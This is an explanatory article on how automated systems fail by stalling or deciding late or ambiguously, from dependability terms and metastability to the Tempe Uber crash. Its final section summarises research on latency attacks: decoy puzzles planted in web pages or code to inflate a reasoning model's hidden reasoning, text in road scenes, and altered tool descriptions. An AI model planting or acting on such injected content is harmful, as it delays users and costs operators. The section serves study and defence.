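# When automated decision systems stall, go silent or give unclear answers: detection, fallback and human takeover

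## Late, missing and ambiguous decisions

An automated decision system is a machine or program that chooses actions based on sensor readings or input data, without a person making each choice. Examples include thermostats, railway signalling, autopilots, card-fraud filters and driverless taxis. These systems sometimes choose the wrong action, and sometimes produce no usable decision when one is needed. The second problem calls for different remedies from the first. Someone or something has to notice that a usable decision is missing, and an action that does not depend on the stalled system has to take its place.

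A car's satellite navigation can fail to give the driver a usable decision in three ways. A decision is late when the device gives the correct instruction to leave the motorway two seconds after the car has passed the exit. A decision is missing when the device freezes with the last map on the screen and never announces the exit. A decision is ambiguous when the device says "continue straight ahead" at a fork where the road splits left and right, so the driver gets an instruction on time but doesn't know which branch to take. Ambiguous outputs from other systems include two labels for one photograph, a score midway between "fraud" and "genuine", and a reply in a format that the receiving program cannot read.

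### The standard classification of failures

The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the outcome of committee work that began in 1980. In its terms, a system's service is its behaviour as users see it, and a failure occurs when that service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, though many errors never do, and a fault is the presumed cause of an error. For example, a worn sensor (the fault) can leave a wrong temperature in a computer's memory (the error) for hours, but a failure occurs only when the wrong value affects what the computer delivers.

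Failures then divide by what is wrong with the service. In a content failure the information is wrong, and in a timing failure it arrives too early or too late. Lateness is the main danger when a decision has to prevent harm. When both content and timing are wrong, the system has either halted, so its output no longer changes, or become erratic and started to babble. The late motorway instruction is a timing failure, and the frozen map is a halt.

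Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" only for a halt in which the system produces no output. A wider definition is more useful to people who depend on the system. It covers any failure in which the system stops doing its job without signalling that it has, whether the output stops or the last image stays on the screen.

This scheme has no separate class for ambiguity. An output that leaves the action undecided is a content failure if the system was supposed to decide it. But a program specified only to return a score between 0 and 1 meets its specification when it returns 0.5. Under the 2004 taxonomy, this can still be a failure, because a service can comply with its specification and be unacceptable to the user. The fault is then in the specification, which did not adequately describe what the system was for. People may recognise such a failure only by its consequences, and they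 may disagree about whether it was a failure.

The taxonomy also separates signalled failures, in which a mechanism inside the system detects the loss and sends a warning, from unsignalled ones, in which no warning comes. The mechanism can itself fail by raising a false alarm or by giving no warning of a real failure. The last two criteria are whether all users see the same failure and how bad the consequences are. Engineers call a failure Byzantine when users see it differently. Consequences range from minor, where the harm is about as large as the benefit of the working service, to catastrophic, where it is orders of magnitude larger.

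### Why a halt without a signal is hard to catch

Users can check a wrong answer against a plausible range or a second instrument, see that a late answer is late when it arrives, and switch to something else after a signalled halt. An unsignalled halt is harder to recognise because a silent system may also be working with nothing to report, or still computing. For example, a driver whose satnav freezes on a long straight motorway expects no instruction for the next forty kilometres, so the silence gives no sign of a fault. Users can eventually tell these cases apart by waiting, but only if they knew when to expect a message.

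In its advisory circular *AC 25.1309-1B*, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure latent if nothing detects or announces it when it occurs. It uses "exposure time" for the period between when an item was last known to work and when it is next known to work. For example, if a household tests its smoke alarm once a month and the alarm fails at a random point between tests, the house goes unprotected for about two weeks on average before anyone finds out.

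Most of those households come to no harm, because a dead alarm matters only if there is also a fire. Latent failures in aircraft are similar, so the FAA requires manufacturers to eliminate, as far as practical, every latent failure that could combine with other specific failures or events to produce a hazardous or catastrophic condition.

A confident but wrong instruction can do more harm than silence, because people follow it. Some designers therefore build components that stop sending messages when they fail, instead of sending erratic ones, a property that Avižienis and colleagues call fail-silent. This helps only if the receiver knows that a message was due.

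### Deadline, safe state and fallback

A deadline is the latest point at which a decision can still prevent the harm in question. During takeoff, that point is a speed, which pilots call V1. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* defines V1 as the maximum speed at which the pilot must take the first action, such as braking, to stop the aircraft within the accelerate-stop distance. It is also the minimum speed at which the pilot can continue the takeoff after the critical engine fails and still reach the required height in the distance allowed. The pilot therefore brakes if an engine fails well before V1 and continues the takeoff if it fails after V1. The crew knows the speed and both actions beforehand, so the pilot does not have to work them out on the runway.

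A safe state is a condition of the plant or vehicle in which nobody has to make a further decision to avoid harm. An international standard for the process industries, quoted in a terminology guide from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, defines it less helpfully as the state of the process when safety is achieved. Each designer still has to work out what that means for a boiler or a conveyor belt.

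A fallback is the action, controller or person that takes over when the normal decision is missing or rejected. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) argues that when there isn't enough evidence to accept a piece of engineering work produced by an AI system, the process should reject it, use a fallback that the engineers declared in advance, or pass it to an authorised person, rather than accepting it by default.

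Tan tried this on a structural analysis of a wing spar. The computed stresses looked favourable, but the evidence that they had stabilised as the calculation grew finer fell short of what the plan required, so the stress criteria went to an engineer for judgement instead of counting as passed. The example clearly illustrates a fallback for an ambiguous result, but it is a single case run by the framework's own author, and Tan claims nothing from it about structural safety.

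### The "fail-" words

Engineers usually call a system fail-safe if it enters a safe state when it fails. Avižienis and colleagues instead use the term for a system whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. The FAA's fail-safe concept tells designers to assume that any single component may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. The techniques it lists include backup systems, which keep a function running rather than shutting it down.

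A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure, at least for a limited time. Under the FAA's definition for landing systems, it can complete the specified phases of the operation after any single component fails, provided that the aircraft has already passed a designated point, such as a set height above the runway called the alert height. If a redundant part of the landing system fails above the alert height, the crew abandons the approach and climbs away, but if it fails below that height, the system completes the landing with its remaining components. The failure of a fail-passive system causes no significant deviation from the flight path, but the crew must then fly the aircraft.

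The terms "fail-open" and "fail-closed" describe what a system does when a check stops working. If a fraud filter stops responding, a fail-open payment system lets purchases through, including fraudulent ones, while a fail-closed system blocks them, including legitimate ones. The terms can be confusing because an open door lets people through but an open electrical switch stops current, so it helps to confirm which meaning is intended before relying on either term.

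These definitions are still changing. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) last issued its general safety vocabulary in 2010. The draft of the next edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds terms for artificial intelligence.

### Machines that can stop and machines that cannot

A factory press can easily be put into a safe state. If its controller stops responding, a brake can stop the ram, which can't crush anyone's hand once it is stationary. The design still has to allow for the fraction of a second the ram takes to stop.

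A lift is similar. Springs apply its brake and electric power holds it off, so a power cut stops the car without anyone making a decision. The trapped passengers are safe at first, but a safe state can stop being safe, for example if someone falls ill or the building catches fire.

An aircraft in flight has no safe state until it is on the ground, and landing takes many more correct decisions. The FAA therefore treats a failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic, unless other guidance defines it differently. No single failure may cause such a condition, and the guideline for its average probability is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, which is stricter than any target set for a lift stopping between floors. At that rate, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would meet a given condition about once a century.

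Road vehicles fall in between. A driverless car can stop almost anywhere, but stopping in the middle of a junction creates other problems, as happened with robotaxis in San Francisco during the December 2025 blackout.

### Waiting as a choice

The table shows why a stalled system is not neutral, even though it has not done anything. "Acting" means taking the protective action, such as braking, shutting down or blocking a payment.

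| | Danger is present | There is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Acting** | The action prevents the harm, if it comes before the deadline | A needless stop: lost production, stranded passengers, sometimes a new hazard |
| **Waiting** | The harm happens | Normal operation continues at no cost |

Waiting is the best choice when there is no danger and the worst when there is, so the probability of danger at which a system should act depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *M* the loss from waiting when it is, and *S* the loss from a needless stop. If acting always prevents the harm, waiting has an expected loss of *pM* and acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*S*. Acting therefore has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *S*/(*S* + *M*). If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the system should act when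 the danger is more than 1% likely. The threshold is even lower for a press, because a needless stop loses a few seconds of production, while a missed danger may mean that someone loses a hand.

A stalled system never makes this comparison. Its designers determined long before, sometimes without noticing, what the machine does when no command arrives. A missing command falls in the upper row of the table for the lift's spring-loaded brake, and in the lower row for a fail-open fraud filter or a valve that stays where it was when its control signal disappears.

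Putting silence in the upper row has drawbacks that the official terms can hide. In the IEC's vocabulary, as Schneider Electric quotes it, a failure that triggers the safety function for no reason and puts the equipment into its safe state counts as a "safe failure". That is accurate for the equipment, but it leaves out the people in the stopped lift and the operator who, after repeated needless shutdowns, starts looking for a way to switch the safety function off.

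### From stall to takeover

Whether a stall leads to harm depends on its cause, whether it is detected, and how it is handled. The cause may be a controller that cannot settle between two options, a computation that runs too long, a broken sensor or a lost message. Something then has to detect the stall, for instance by checking whether a deadline has passed. Detection is easier if the system reports its uncertainty or abstains, which means stating that it will not decide the case. A fallback then supplies the missing action, and a person takes over if the fallback cannot fully handle the case.

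Detection, human takeover and braking all use up time before the same deadline. Suppose a vehicle is four seconds from a collision, its monitor needs one second to notice that the automated system has stalled, and its brakes need two seconds to stop it. The driver then has one second to look up, understand the scene and press the pedal.

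## Why a controller hesitates between options

A controller can miss a deadline even when every part of it works and all its data are correct, because two options can be so evenly matched that it takes unusually long to choose between them. The classic illustration is Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) argues that the donkey illustrates a limit on any physical device that has to choose between separate options.

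### Why some choices stay unmade

Lamport puts the bales at positions 0 and 1 on a line. Let *A*(*x*) be the position, after a fixed time *t*, of a donkey that started at *x*. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so *A*(0) = 0 and *A*(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that the donkey, like other physical mechanisms, is continuous, which means that a small enough change in where it starts makes only a small change in where it ends up. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, *A*(*x*) must therefore pass through every value in between. So for some starting positions, the donkey has not reached either bale by time *t*.

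The argument works for any *t*, including one long enough for the donkey to starve. Giving the donkey a preference for the right-hand bale doesn't help, because it only moves the balance point to the left. Lamport's general principle is that no device can choose between separate options within a guaranteed time if the choice depends on an input that varies smoothly.

His main example is a driver who stops at a railway crossing without barriers as a train approaches. A driver who arrives long before the train will cross safely, and one who arrives after the train will wait for it to pass. By continuity, there are arrival times in between for which the car is on the track when the train comes. A driver in that position starts to cross and then hesitates, perhaps switching several times between brake and accelerator. A barrier makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because the driver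 may still be hesitating as the barrier comes down.

Lamport calls it an open question whether anyone has died this way, since investigators are unlikely to find a cause they have never considered. The probability is very small, but nobody knows whether that means once in an eon or once a year.

His second example is a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road, who must pass it on the left or the right. At a constant speed, some starting positions lead straight into the tree. A driver who can stop can avoid the crash by slowing down according to how close the car will come to the tree, so that it halts before it could hit. The driver may then sit there for a long time without choosing a side.

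Stopping works here because the points where the car can halt in front of the tree connect the left and right routes in an unbroken curve that avoids the trunk. At the crossing, the car can only move along a line that the track cuts across, so no unbroken curve can connect the two sides without touching the track. An aircraft can steer in any direction but can't stop, and Lamport shows that if it must fly past a stationary balloon, some starting positions still lead to a collision.

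### Defaults, noise and quantum mechanics

Lamport argues that the default people usually suggest, such as "if you can't decide, wait", only moves the decision back one level, because the driver must now decide whether he is undecided. Branicky (1993) reached the same result with differential equations in *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter*. An arbiter is a device that reports which of two signals came first. Branicky proved that no arbiter built from components with finite gain can always answer within a fixed time, even with a third output meaning "I don't know".

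Defaults are still useful, because the second decision can be much easier than the first. A driver may need seconds to decide whether to cross ahead of a train, while an electronic timer needs a tiny fraction of a second to register that no answer has come. In principle the timer can also be late, but its designers can make the chance of that negligible.

Another suggestion is to remove the choice. A driver could always wait for the train, but nobody will when it is an hour away. Combining the options sometimes works, and Lamport recommends it for people who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. It doesn't work for the tree, because a path halfway between left and right leads into the trunk.

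A more serious objection is that real devices are noisy. Nobody can balance a ball on a knife edge, because tiny vibrations knock it off. Lamport accepts that noise prevents anyone from starving the donkey on purpose, but says the donkey can still starve by accident. If the ball starts at a random position, a vibration is as likely to push it towards the balance point as away from it. Branicky doubts the practical value of proofs that an arbiter can hang forever, because of this noise. The two positions are compatible, because noise makes an endless delay implausible but does not stop some decisions from coming late.

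A device may still fail to decide within a fixed time even if it relies on a quantum measurement with only two possible results, such as an electron's spin, which can be either "up" or "down". Lamport analysed a device in which a magnet deflects an electron towards one of two detectors according to its spin. To finish in a fixed time, the device must release the electron from within a limited region of space. By the uncertainty principle, the electron's possible speed then has no upper limit. There is thus a small chance that it moves too fast for the magnet to deflect it enough to hit either detector, and it passes between them. Lamport admits that he has no general argument covering every quantum device. In his 2012 revision, he added that a later analysis had confirmed his conclusion about this one.

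### How long indecision lasts in a circuit

Computer circuits can get stuck between two values, a condition engineers call metastability. A computer might use 0 volts for a 0 and 5 volts for a 1. If an external device changes its signal just as the computer reads it, the computer may get 2.5 volts, which some circuits treat as a 0 and others as a 1. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, compares metastability to a miniature-golf ball stopped on top of a hump, where the slightest breeze will send it down one side or the other.

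A circuit leaves this state because its internal feedback amplifies any small imbalance. A voltage difference that starts at *V*₀ grows as *V*₀ exp(*t*/τ), where τ (tau) is a time constant that depends on the circuit. The circuit has decided once the difference reaches some threshold *V*₁, which takes a time of τ ln(*V*₁/*V*₀). If all starting differences up to *V*₁ are equally likely, the probability that the circuit is still undecided after time *t* is

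*P* = exp(−*t*/τ)

Suppose τ is 0.2 seconds, which is far too slow for a chip but easier to picture. The chance of still being undecided is 0.67% after one second and 0.0045% after two, so each extra second divides it by about 150. Buridan's principle implies that the chance never reaches zero, but if the system can wait a little longer, its designer can make the chance as small as necessary.

The circuits that do this waiting are called synchronisers. They take in a signal from outside and hold it for a set time before the rest of the chip uses it. Ginosar derives the mean time between failures (MTBF) as

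MTBF = exp(*S*/τ) / (*T*w × *F*c × *F*d)

Here *S* is the waiting time, *F*c is how often the circuit samples its input, and *F*d is how often the input changes. *T*w is the width of the short window around each sample in which a change can cause metastability. Multiplying the three terms in the denominator gives the number of times per second the circuit becomes metastable.

In Ginosar's first example, a circuit that samples its input a billion times a second becomes metastable two million times a second. Waiting one nanosecond, or 100 times its τ of 10 picoseconds, gives an MTBF of about 4 × 10²⁹ years. In his second example, a chip runs at low voltage and high temperature, which makes τ ten times longer. Although its input changes only a thousand times a second, a one-nanosecond wait gives an MTBF of about two minutes by the formula (Ginosar says about one). Waiting two nanoseconds raises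 it to about a month, and three to more than 1,000 years. Kinniment's (2009) rule of thumb is that a single synchroniser needs about 35 τ to reach an MTBF of a century.

These figures hold only if inputs don't cluster around the balance point. Kinniment warns that inputs can be "malicious", meaning they cause metastability every time. Lamport notes that a test circuit designed to find the balance point can make an arbiter hang for milliseconds when it normally decides within a microsecond.

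Two circuits that read the same input can also settle on different answers. Ginosar describes a spacecraft, which he calls J, whose power supply burned out after it had passed a year of ground tests. Two parallel synchronisers read the same signal, and one could settle on 1 while the other settled on 0, which switched on too many units at once. The remedy is to make each decision in one place and send the result to everything that needs it.

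### Switching back and forth between plans

A robot or driverless car usually recalculates its plan several times a second. This helps it react to changes, but can also make it switch repeatedly between two plans that are about equally good. Suppose a delivery robot approaching a pillar gives passing on the left a score of 10.0 and passing on the right a score of 10.1, where lower is better. If sensor noise shifts each score by up to 0.3 at every recalculation, the side with the lower score keeps changing. The robot turns a little left, then a little right, while it keeps moving towards the pillar.

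The exponential formula can't be relied on here. A metastable circuit settles because feedback amplifies a small lead. A planner that starts from scratch each time discards any lead one option has gained, so waiting longer doesn't necessarily bring it closer to a decision.

One remedy is hysteresis, which means reversing a decision only when conditions have changed by a set margin. For example, a thermostat that switches the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C avoids clicking on and off around 20°C. The delivery robot could keep its current route unless the other scores better by at least 1.0, which is more than noise alone can produce. A wide margin like this makes the robot's movement steadier, but the robot will sometimes stay on a route that really is worse and will react later when a person gradually moves into its way.

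Another remedy is commitment, in which the controller keeps to a plan for a fixed time or until it passes a certain point. Pilots commit to a takeoff once they pass V1, the decision speed. Commitment is risky when the situation changes after the choice, since a car at 45 mph covers about 20 metres during a one-second commitment. Designers can let an emergency override the plan, but the controller then has to decide what counts as an emergency, and a sensitive override brings back some of the switching the commitment was meant to prevent.

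### Two parties waiting for each other

Hesitation can also involve two decision-makers. Lamport describes two people, Alice and Bob, who are walking towards each other and must each choose to pass on the left or the right. From Alice's point of view, Bob is in the same position as the driver approaching the tree. They will stop before they collide, but there is no limit on how long they may take to get past each other.

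Two robots with the same software can get stuck at a doorway if both repeatedly give way, wait two seconds and set off again together. Random waiting times usually solve this. If each attempt has an independent one-in-two chance of breaking the tie, the chance that the robots are still stuck after ten attempts is about one in a thousand. A fixed rule, such as "the robot on the right goes first", is faster but only works if everyone at the doorway follows it.

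### The freezing robot problem

A robot in a crowd can also stop because it finds no acceptable option. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) explains that once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) adds that a feasible path usually exists.

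A common explanation is that predictions become less certain further into the future. A pedestrian who walks at 1.3 metres per second and may turn at any moment could be anywhere within 1.3 metres of their starting point after one second, and within almost four metres after three. By then, the area a robot must avoid fills a four-metre corridor from wall to wall, and a few such pedestrians can block a whole square.

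Trautman and Krause instead attribute the problem to predicting people's movements as if the robot were not there, and say that predictive uncertainty has "little to do with" it. If a row of people walks towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, even a perfect forecast of their current paths contains no gap, so the robot stops. In practice, people make room for someone who keeps walking, and a robot that expects this can find a path.

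Either explanation can be right, depending on the crowd. If a gap already exists, a robot that overestimates uncertainty can miss it, and a better estimate will get the robot moving. But better estimates of each person's separate path won't help if the gap opens only when someone steps aside.

Much recent work tries to improve the estimates. *Don't Risk It!* (2026) trains a model on safe and unsafe robot paths, so that it learns uncertainty about the collision risk of a particular path rather than about the scene in general. The paper reports fewer collisions, less freezing and more completed trips than leading alternatives, both in dense crowds and with noisy sensors. This suggests uncertainty matters more than Trautman and Krause allowed, at least for some planners. *CoCoNav* (2026) applies conformal prediction, which uses the errors in earlier predictions to set the size of the area to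 avoid. This method doesn't assume a particular shape for the error distribution, but it makes other assumptions that are hard to meet in a crowd, because the errors change as the scene changes.

A robot can also stay out of places where it is likely to freeze. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts pedestrians' paths and uses them to construct a "potential freezing zone" for the robot to avoid. This requires a detour, which may not be possible in a packed station.

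Modelling cooperation carries a more serious risk. A plan that relies on people stepping aside is unsafe when the robot meets someone looking at a phone, as it sometimes will. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, points out that robots in a team can share their planned paths or follow common rules, but that other agents may not coordinate with the robot at all. It studies planners that do not rely on others to help avoid collisions, but acknowledges the problem of freezing in dense crowds.

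It is hard to tell which approach works best. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report how dense the simulated crowds were, or what happened at densities beyond those used in development. A robot that moves smoothly through the crowds it trained on may still freeze in denser ones.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, at a place without a crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept changing how it classified her.

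| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
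| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer around it; the system starts a one-second suppression of braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
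| 0.02 | 39.0 | No new classification | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The system predicted an object's path from its classification and previous positions. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the previous positions, so it treated a woman who had been walking across the road for several seconds as an object that had just appeared. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

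Changing labels are normal when sensors detect a person and a bicycle together at night, unlike the perfectly balanced case of Buridan's principle, which is rare. The mistake was to let each change erase the record of her movement, which would have shown that she was crossing, regardless of the label.

Based on its recorded speeds, the car was nearly 50 metres from the point of impact when it first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the collision. The system's limits allowed it to build up to a braking rate of 7 metres per second squared over 1.4 seconds. If it had started braking then, and ignoring any delay in the brakes themselves, it could have stopped in about 42 metres, before the point of impact.

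The system did not detect the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then delayed its response for a second. Uber had designed this "action suppression" to prevent false alarms from causing unnecessary hard braking. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when it began. She had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

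The car slowed by only 2.7 mph during the one-second suppression, when it was already slowing for a planned turn. Braking at the system's limit slows a car by about 16 mph in one second. After the suppression ended, the system still did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that would prevent the collision altogether.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the suppression, after testing shorter versions, and let the car brake hard even when that would only soften an impact. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The company reported no increase in false alarms without the suppression, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph,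 so this is weak evidence of how often the car would have braked needlessly at 45 mph.

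## Slow answers from learned models, accidental and provoked

A controller can also miss a deadline because one of its parts takes too long to compute an answer. A thermostat's program does almost the same work every time it runs, so its designers can calculate its longest running time in advance. Many learned models, which are programs that get their behaviour from training data, need far more computation for some inputs than for others. This sometimes makes them late by accident, and an attacker who knows which inputs take longest can use those inputs to delay them.

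### Where the time goes

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), lists the parts of a model whose running time depends on the input. One is the clean-up step in an object detector, a program that finds objects such as cars and pedestrians in a camera image. The detector usually draws several overlapping boxes around each object, and the clean-up step compares them and discards the duplicates. In the worst case it compares every box with every other, making 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000. A tracker then matches the remaining boxes to objects from earlier frames, which also takes longer when the street is crowded.

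A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its response time is roughly

response time = *W* + *R* + *nt*

Here *W* is the time spent waiting for the network and for a free processor, *R* is the time to read the question, *n* is the number of tokens written, and *t* is the time per token. If *t* is 0.02 seconds, the model writes a 30-token answer in 0.6 seconds. A reasoning model first writes intermediate steps, which the user often can't see, and 5,000 tokens of these steps add 100 seconds.

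Models tend to reason longer on harder questions, but the length is difficult to predict. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, found that three reasoning models spent an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku puzzle, compared with 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They suspect that the models spend longer on Sudoku because they can check each small step, and so have more chances to go back and try again.

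Missing information can also prolong the reasoning. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) summarises work by Fan and colleagues (2025), who found that when a question lacks an essential premise, reasoning models tend to reason in loops instead of abstaining. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and act on its output. Some agents kept simulating what an action would do instead of trying it and checking the result.

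Queues add further delay when many users share a processor. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a request's arrival to its completion is *s*/(1 − ρ), where *s* is the average processing time and ρ (rho) is the share of capacity in use. If *s* is 0.1 seconds, requests take 0.2 seconds on average at 50% load and 1 second at 90%. In the same model, the slowest 1% of requests take at least 4.6 times the average, or 4.6 seconds at 90% load.

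### Why the slowest 1% matters

If a model answers 99 of every 100 requests in 0.2 seconds and the other one in 10 seconds, its average is about 0.3 seconds, which is within a half-second deadline. A robot that needs ten decisions a second will still get a late one every ten seconds on average, and an agent that makes 50 calls in a row has about a 40% chance of at least one ten-second delay. Engineers therefore also measure the 99th percentile (p99), the time within which 99% of answers arrive.

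A moderate increase in load can have a large effect on the p99. Gu and colleagues describe GateDrain, an attack on systems in which a small model on a device answers the easy cases and sends uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. Slightly altered images made the small model uncertain about almost everything, which raised the share of cases it sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9% and roughly doubled the cloud's workload. In a case study where the cloud was already near capacity, the p99 for other users rose more than tenfold. Under four assumptions about when requests arrive, the p99 rose by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8. It was always 1.6 to 1.7 seconds during the attack, so this range mostly reflects how fast the service was beforehand.

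### Inputs built to slow a system down

Shumailov and colleagues (2021) introduced "sponge examples", inputs that make a model use as much time and energy as possible. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), these inputs increased both about thirtyfold in language models whose workings the researchers could inspect. A single input also slowed a commercial translation service's response from about a millisecond to several seconds. Most of the effect on language models came from processing and generating more tokens. Image classifiers were less vulnerable, and a later study that Gu and colleagues cite could not reproduce the original results and found an energy increase of at most about 3%.

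Attacks on object detectors add faint patterns to images that cause the detector to report thousands of nonexistent objects. In *Overload* (2023), such images took about 13 times as long to process on a small computer of the kind used in robots, roughly 200 milliseconds instead of 16. *SlowTrack* (2023) also targets the tracker, which keeps an object in memory for a while after it disappears, so phantom objects from one frame create more work in the next. The attack made the tracking stage 454 times slower on average, but the whole camera system only 28 times slower.

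The two figures differ because the attack leaves the other stages alone. If a stage normally takes a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *A* times slower, the total becomes 1 + *f*(*A* − 1) times as long. SlowTrack's averages fit a tracker that normally takes about 6% of the time. For a system that normally finishes in time *T* and has a deadline *D*, the attack causes a miss only if

*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*f*

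If the system normally needs half the time available, a stage that takes up 6% of its running time must become almost 18 times slower before the answer is late.

Many of these attacks are meant to leave the model's answers unchanged so that accuracy checks don't detect them, but the answers sometimes change anyway. When researchers ran SlowTrack on another small computer, a standard tracking score with a maximum of 100 fell from 57 to 1. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) points out that latency attacks on detectors reduce accuracy as well as speed, so they cause both content and timing failures.

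The published slowdowns also depend heavily on the equipment. Monteuuis and colleagues, whose study Gu and colleagues review, retested four attacks on the clean-up step using 15 versions of one family of detectors. The attacks did not carry over to other versions or sizes, so an attacker would have to know exactly which detector a car uses. The researchers calculated that the clean-up step would stay within a budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds on a graphics processor, even if the detector passed on as many boxes as it can. On an ordinary processor, an older version could take two seconds.

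### Making a reasoning model think longer

Kumar and colleagues hid decoy puzzles in material that a reasoning model reads while answering a question, such as a web page or a code file. The model solves the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answers the question normally. The user gets a correct answer later than usual, and the application's operator pays for the extra tokens.

The attack made OpenAI's o1 model use 13 times as many reasoning tokens on one set of factual questions and 46 times as many on another, without reducing accuracy on either. The multiples differ mostly because the model normally used about 570 tokens per question on the first set and only 160 on the second. Under attack, it used about 7,150 and 7,440, so the delay would be similar in both cases.

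The attack also increased reasoning in three coding agents, by up to 4.3 times in Codex, 2.8 times in Claude Code and 12.7 times in OpenCode, and all the resulting programs still passed their tests. Newer models were no more resistant. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Later attacks target robots and the tools that agents use. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, placed readable text in road scenes that a vision-language model had to interpret. The strongest text made the model almost seven times slower, and a printed version made it up to 4.7 times slower. Such text is hard to block because a robot has to read real signs. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that alters only the descriptions of an agent's tools. It led agents into chains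 of tool calls exceeding 60,000 tokens, though they still completed their tasks.

### Where researchers have tested the attacks

Two further attacks came closer to real traffic. *SlowPerception* (2024) used a projector to put the misleading pattern into driving scenes, and the camera system then took 2.5 seconds on average to process the images. CP-FREEZER, which Gu and colleagues describe, sends messages to cars that share sensor data. It pushed processing time above three seconds per frame on a real vehicle testbed. None of the attacks on vehicle perception in the survey was fully tested on the road.

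| Test setting | Attack | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial services and products | Sponge examples, OverThink | OverThink used pages and code that the researchers had altered themselves |
| Vehicle testbed | CP-FREEZER | Whether it works in ordinary traffic |
| Projector or printed text in front of a camera | SlowPerception, text in road scenes | Whether a real vehicle would crash; SlowPerception's 97% collision rate comes from a simulator |
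| Small computer processing digital images | Overload | Whether a camera would pick up the pattern |
| Driving simulator | SlowTrack, with crashes in about 95% of runs | Whether it works in the physical world, which its authors call unclear |
| Public test software and a model of a queue | GateDrain | The effect on a live cloud service |

### What the defences cost

The most direct defence limits how much work a slow stage accepts. *TrackShield* (2026) measures how many comparisons a tracker makes in ordinary scenes and sets a limit just above that. In one test video, the limit was 564 pairs of boxes and remembered objects per frame. SlowTrack had filled the tracker with about 1,700 objects, so a frame with 500 boxes could have produced more than 800,000 pairs. The full defence cut tracking time under attack from 140 to 6 milliseconds and the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline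 from 100% to 0.7%.

This protection added about one millisecond per frame. It lowered the tracking score in ordinary scenes by about one point at a cautious setting, but from 57 to 15 at the most aggressive one. It can't restore accuracy during an attack or protect earlier stages. In a tracker that also recognises objects by their appearance, the recognition step took almost 11 seconds before the limit could take effect.

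A limit must come before the slow step it is meant to shorten. Capping the number of boxes that leave a detector's clean-up step doesn't reduce the comparisons inside it. It does reduce the tracker's work, but the cap of ten boxes that Monteuuis and colleagues tested would discard real pedestrians and cars on a busy street.

Training can also reduce slowdowns. *Can't Slow me Down* trained a detector to resist phantom objects, which raised its speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second. For one kind of text classifier, a similar approach removed almost all the slowdown but lowered accuracy on normal inputs by 8 to 18 percentage points.

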